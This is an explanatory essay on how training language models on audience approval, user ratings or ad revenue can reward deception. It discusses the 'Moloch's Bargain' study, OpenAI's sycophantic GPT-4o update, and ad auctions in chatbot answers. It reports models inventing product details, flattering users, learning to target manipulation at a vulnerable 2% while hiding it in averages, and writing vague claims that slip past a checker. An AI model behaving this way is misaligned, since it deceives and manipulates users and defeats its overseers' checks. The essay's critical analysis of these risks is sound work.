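### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether this kind of training makes models less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

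A second model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 characters. It read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, then wrote down each character's thoughts and chose that character's favourite. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They gave a third model, GPT-4o, each message along with its source and asked whether the message was harmful in specific ways, such as misrepresenting the product.

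The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The 6.3% is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%. The table shows each win rate with the harm from the same run, using the version that learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

| Task and model | Wins against the model before training | Harm | Rate before | Rate after |
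|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The sales results are weak on their own. The test set had 1,024 products, so if each got one pitch, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to attribute to chance. El and Zou measured five kinds of harm in two models with two training methods, and harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The comparisons overlap, but together they are better evidence than any of the sales figures.

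Both measures that fell were of disinformation in Llama's social media posts. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen, and became more popular while making up less. So competition for an audience doesn't always favour falsehood. Its effect probably depends on what the model already does and what the audience likes.

In one example of how the training can go wrong, a model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material before training. After training, the pitch praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", which appears nowhere in the product description. The model had that description and was instructed to stay truthful. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches and would never receive the case, so they couldn't tell that the silicone was invented. An invented detail could therefore earn the same reward as an honest one, and a more knowledgeable model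 would have faced the same incentive.

Real customers return products and leave bad reviews, which would penalize some of these made-up claims. The Batch newsletter's *Agents Go Shopping, Intelligence Redefined, Better Text in Pictures* adds that the 20 personas came from film characters, and calls the small simulated audience a significant limitation. El and Zou tested one result on people. Asked which description would make them more likely to buy, participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the share among simulated customers. This shows that the pitches appeal to people, but not that misleading claims are the reason.

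Deception can account for only a small part of the gain. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's trained sales pitches. If all of those had won instead of half, they would have added 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Unless the checks missed many deceptive pitches, a company could throw out the flagged ones and keep most of the benefit. These results don't support the suggestion in the name "bargain" that sales pitches must sacrifice honesty to succeed.

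The harm rates compare each trained model with the same model before training, so the cause of any change is partly uncertain. In the simpler version, Qwen gained only 0.08 points from sales training, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of that rise may come from training the model on its own writing, regardless of what the audience prefers. A control model trained on randomly chosen pitches would separate this effect from the effect of training on audience preferences.

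### Training on users' approval

Chatbots can be trained on ratings from real users instead of a simulated audience. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Small-scale tests with users had looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some of its own testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

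People often like flattery, so flattering answers will tend to pass a test of whether people like the answers. The problem gets worse if the model can predict which users flattery works on. For example, 2% of users might respond very well to flattery while the other 98% dislike it.

| Behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
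| Flatters everyone | 60% | 95% | 60.7% |
| Flatters only the 2% | 70% | 95% | 70.5% |

A model that can't tell users apart gets the most approval by being honest with everyone. Once it understands people well enough to identify the few who reward flattery, it can get more approval by flattering them. A company that looked only at average approval would see a slight improvement.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found this pattern in language models they trained on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. The researchers tried to prevent this with further safety training and with other language models as judges. Both helped in some settings, but in others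 the manipulation became subtler. Because the users were again simulated, the study can't show how often a real chatbot would learn this behavior, but it does show that the behavior is hard to detect in an average over all users.

### Advertising inside chatbot answers

A chatbot that carries ads combines the two systems, since one model can detect the user's worries and also write the text around the ad. Microsoft was testing ads in its AI search in 2023, and Perplexity, an AI search company, began showing them in 2024. Google is piloting Direct Offers, which The Batch describes as presenting special offers to people who look for products in Google's AI Mode. When OpenAI announced its first tests of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence the answers.

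Researchers have meanwhile worked out how an auction for such ads might run. Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content*, most of them at Google Research, imagine an answer about pet care that mentions one sponsor's pet food after a sentence on understanding a pet's needs and another's after a sentence on vet check-ups. The same ad gets more clicks in one passage than in another, so the system needs a predicted click rate for every combination of ad and passage. The auction then chooses the combination with the highest "welfare", which the paper defines as the platform's revenue plus the advertisers' utility. Payments cancel out, which leaves

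$$\text{welfare} = \sum_i v_i \times \text{(probability of a click on ad } i)$$

where $v_i$ is what a click is worth to advertiser $i$. The person who asked about her dog isn't in the sum. In this design the platform can also choose the order of the passages and tell the language model to write the answer in that order, so bids can affect how the answer reads.

*Truthful by Omission* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the answer and its order before anyone bids. This protects the answer, but it means that a higher bid can leave an advertiser with fewer clicks. Readers go from top to bottom and stop at their first click, so early ads take clicks from later ones, and a higher bid can rearrange the ads so that a competitor appears ahead of the bidder. Advertisers would then have a reason to bid less than a click is worth to them.

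The solution is to leave out some ads at random, early ones more often. If $p_r$ is the chance that a reader who reaches ad $r$ clicks it, the system keeps that ad with probability

$$a_r = \frac{1}{1 + p_r + p_{r+1} + \dots + p_k}$$

where $k$ is the number of ads in the answer. Suppose there are two ads and each has a 50% chance of a click from a reader who reaches it. The system shows the first half the time and the second two thirds of the time. The first gets a click from 25% of readers. The other 75% go on to the second, and $0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5$ is also 25%. Position no longer matters, and advertisers do best by bidding what a click is really worth to them. The method guarantees at least half of the best possible click value, and in simulations with several ads it averaged 89% to 96%.

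Liu and colleagues say they treat answer quality as a separate objective, which is reasonable for an auction paper. Fixing the answer first keeps bids out of any single reply, but not out of training. Suppose someone asks which running shoes to buy. A chatbot could truthfully say that her current pair will last another year, which leaves nowhere to put an ad, or it could truthfully compare five new pairs, with room for two ads. If 25% of readers click each ad and a click pays $1, the comparison earns 50 cents on average. A model trained even partly on revenue would learn to favor answers like the comparison. No advertiser would have directly influenced either reply, so a company could keep a promise about individual answers and still have a chatbot that rarely tells people to buy nothing. To prevent this, the promise would also have to cover the training signal.

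Sales agents come closest to the experiment by El and Zou. According to Meta, more than a million businesses use its AI agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales. Mark Zuckerberg said he expects more of these products to work like the ad system, where businesses pay only when Meta gets results for them. That protects businesses from paying for nothing, and everyone benefits when an agent sells well by answering questions quickly. Meta didn't say whether it trains the agents on sales. If it does, the training also needs to count customers' complaints and returns, which the simulated shoppers couldn't provide.

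### Putting the knowledge to use

The optimistic case is that companies can now get labels that older systems had no practical way to collect. "Moloch's Bargain" is some evidence for this. A language model given a product description and a question caught the invented silicone, and El and Zou report that human evaluators validated the accuracy of its checks. Language models already read every public post in two of Instagram's main feeds, and Meta says it can use the resulting signals for content policy enforcement as well as ranking. Ads should be even cheaper to check, since the software can read an ad once and the platform may then show it thousands of times.

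The effect of a fraud score depends on where it enters the system. Suppose a language model gives an investment ad a 90% chance of being fraudulent. The advertiser bids $2.00 a click, and a viewer has a 4% chance of clicking, so the ad is worth 8 cents a showing. If the fraud score is used only as an input to the click model, it makes the click prediction more accurate, and it may raise the prediction for people who have clicked on scams before.

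The platform could instead subtract the viewer's expected loss. Say that one in 100 people who click a fraudulent ad of this kind loses $500. The expected loss per showing is then

$$0.04 \times 0.90 \times 0.01 \times \$500 = \$0.18$$

The ad's score falls from 8 cents to minus 10, so nobody sees the ad. An honest investment ad with the same bid and click rate but a 1% fraud score loses only 0.2 cents. Both versions use the same language model with the same knowledge of fraud. The second version also needs someone to decide that the viewer's $500 counts and to accept the lost revenue.

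Subtracting the expected loss also improves on the penalty bids Meta described. In the earlier example, those bids still let the scam ad reach the viewer most likely to click. The expected loss grows with the click rate, as the ad's value does, so a high click rate can't outweigh it.

A label can become less reliable once a writing model trains against it. If AdLlama lost points for every claim that a checker flagged, it would learn to avoid false claims, but also to make claims the checker misses. One of El and Zou's trained models wrote that the watch case used "high-quality materials", which is too vague to be false. A company can keep a second checker out of training and have people read a random sample of the ads that passed both. Buyers' complaints about approved ads are even better evidence of what the checkers miss.

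Grief is harder to handle than fraud because the right response varies so much between people. A language model would detect condolences in the comments more reliably than older software. But some parents in Eric Meyer's position might have wanted to see the picture, so asking first would be the safer rule. An ad model trained on clicks could use the same condolences to learn that bereaved people often click on ads for psychics, and its training would count each of those clicks as a success.
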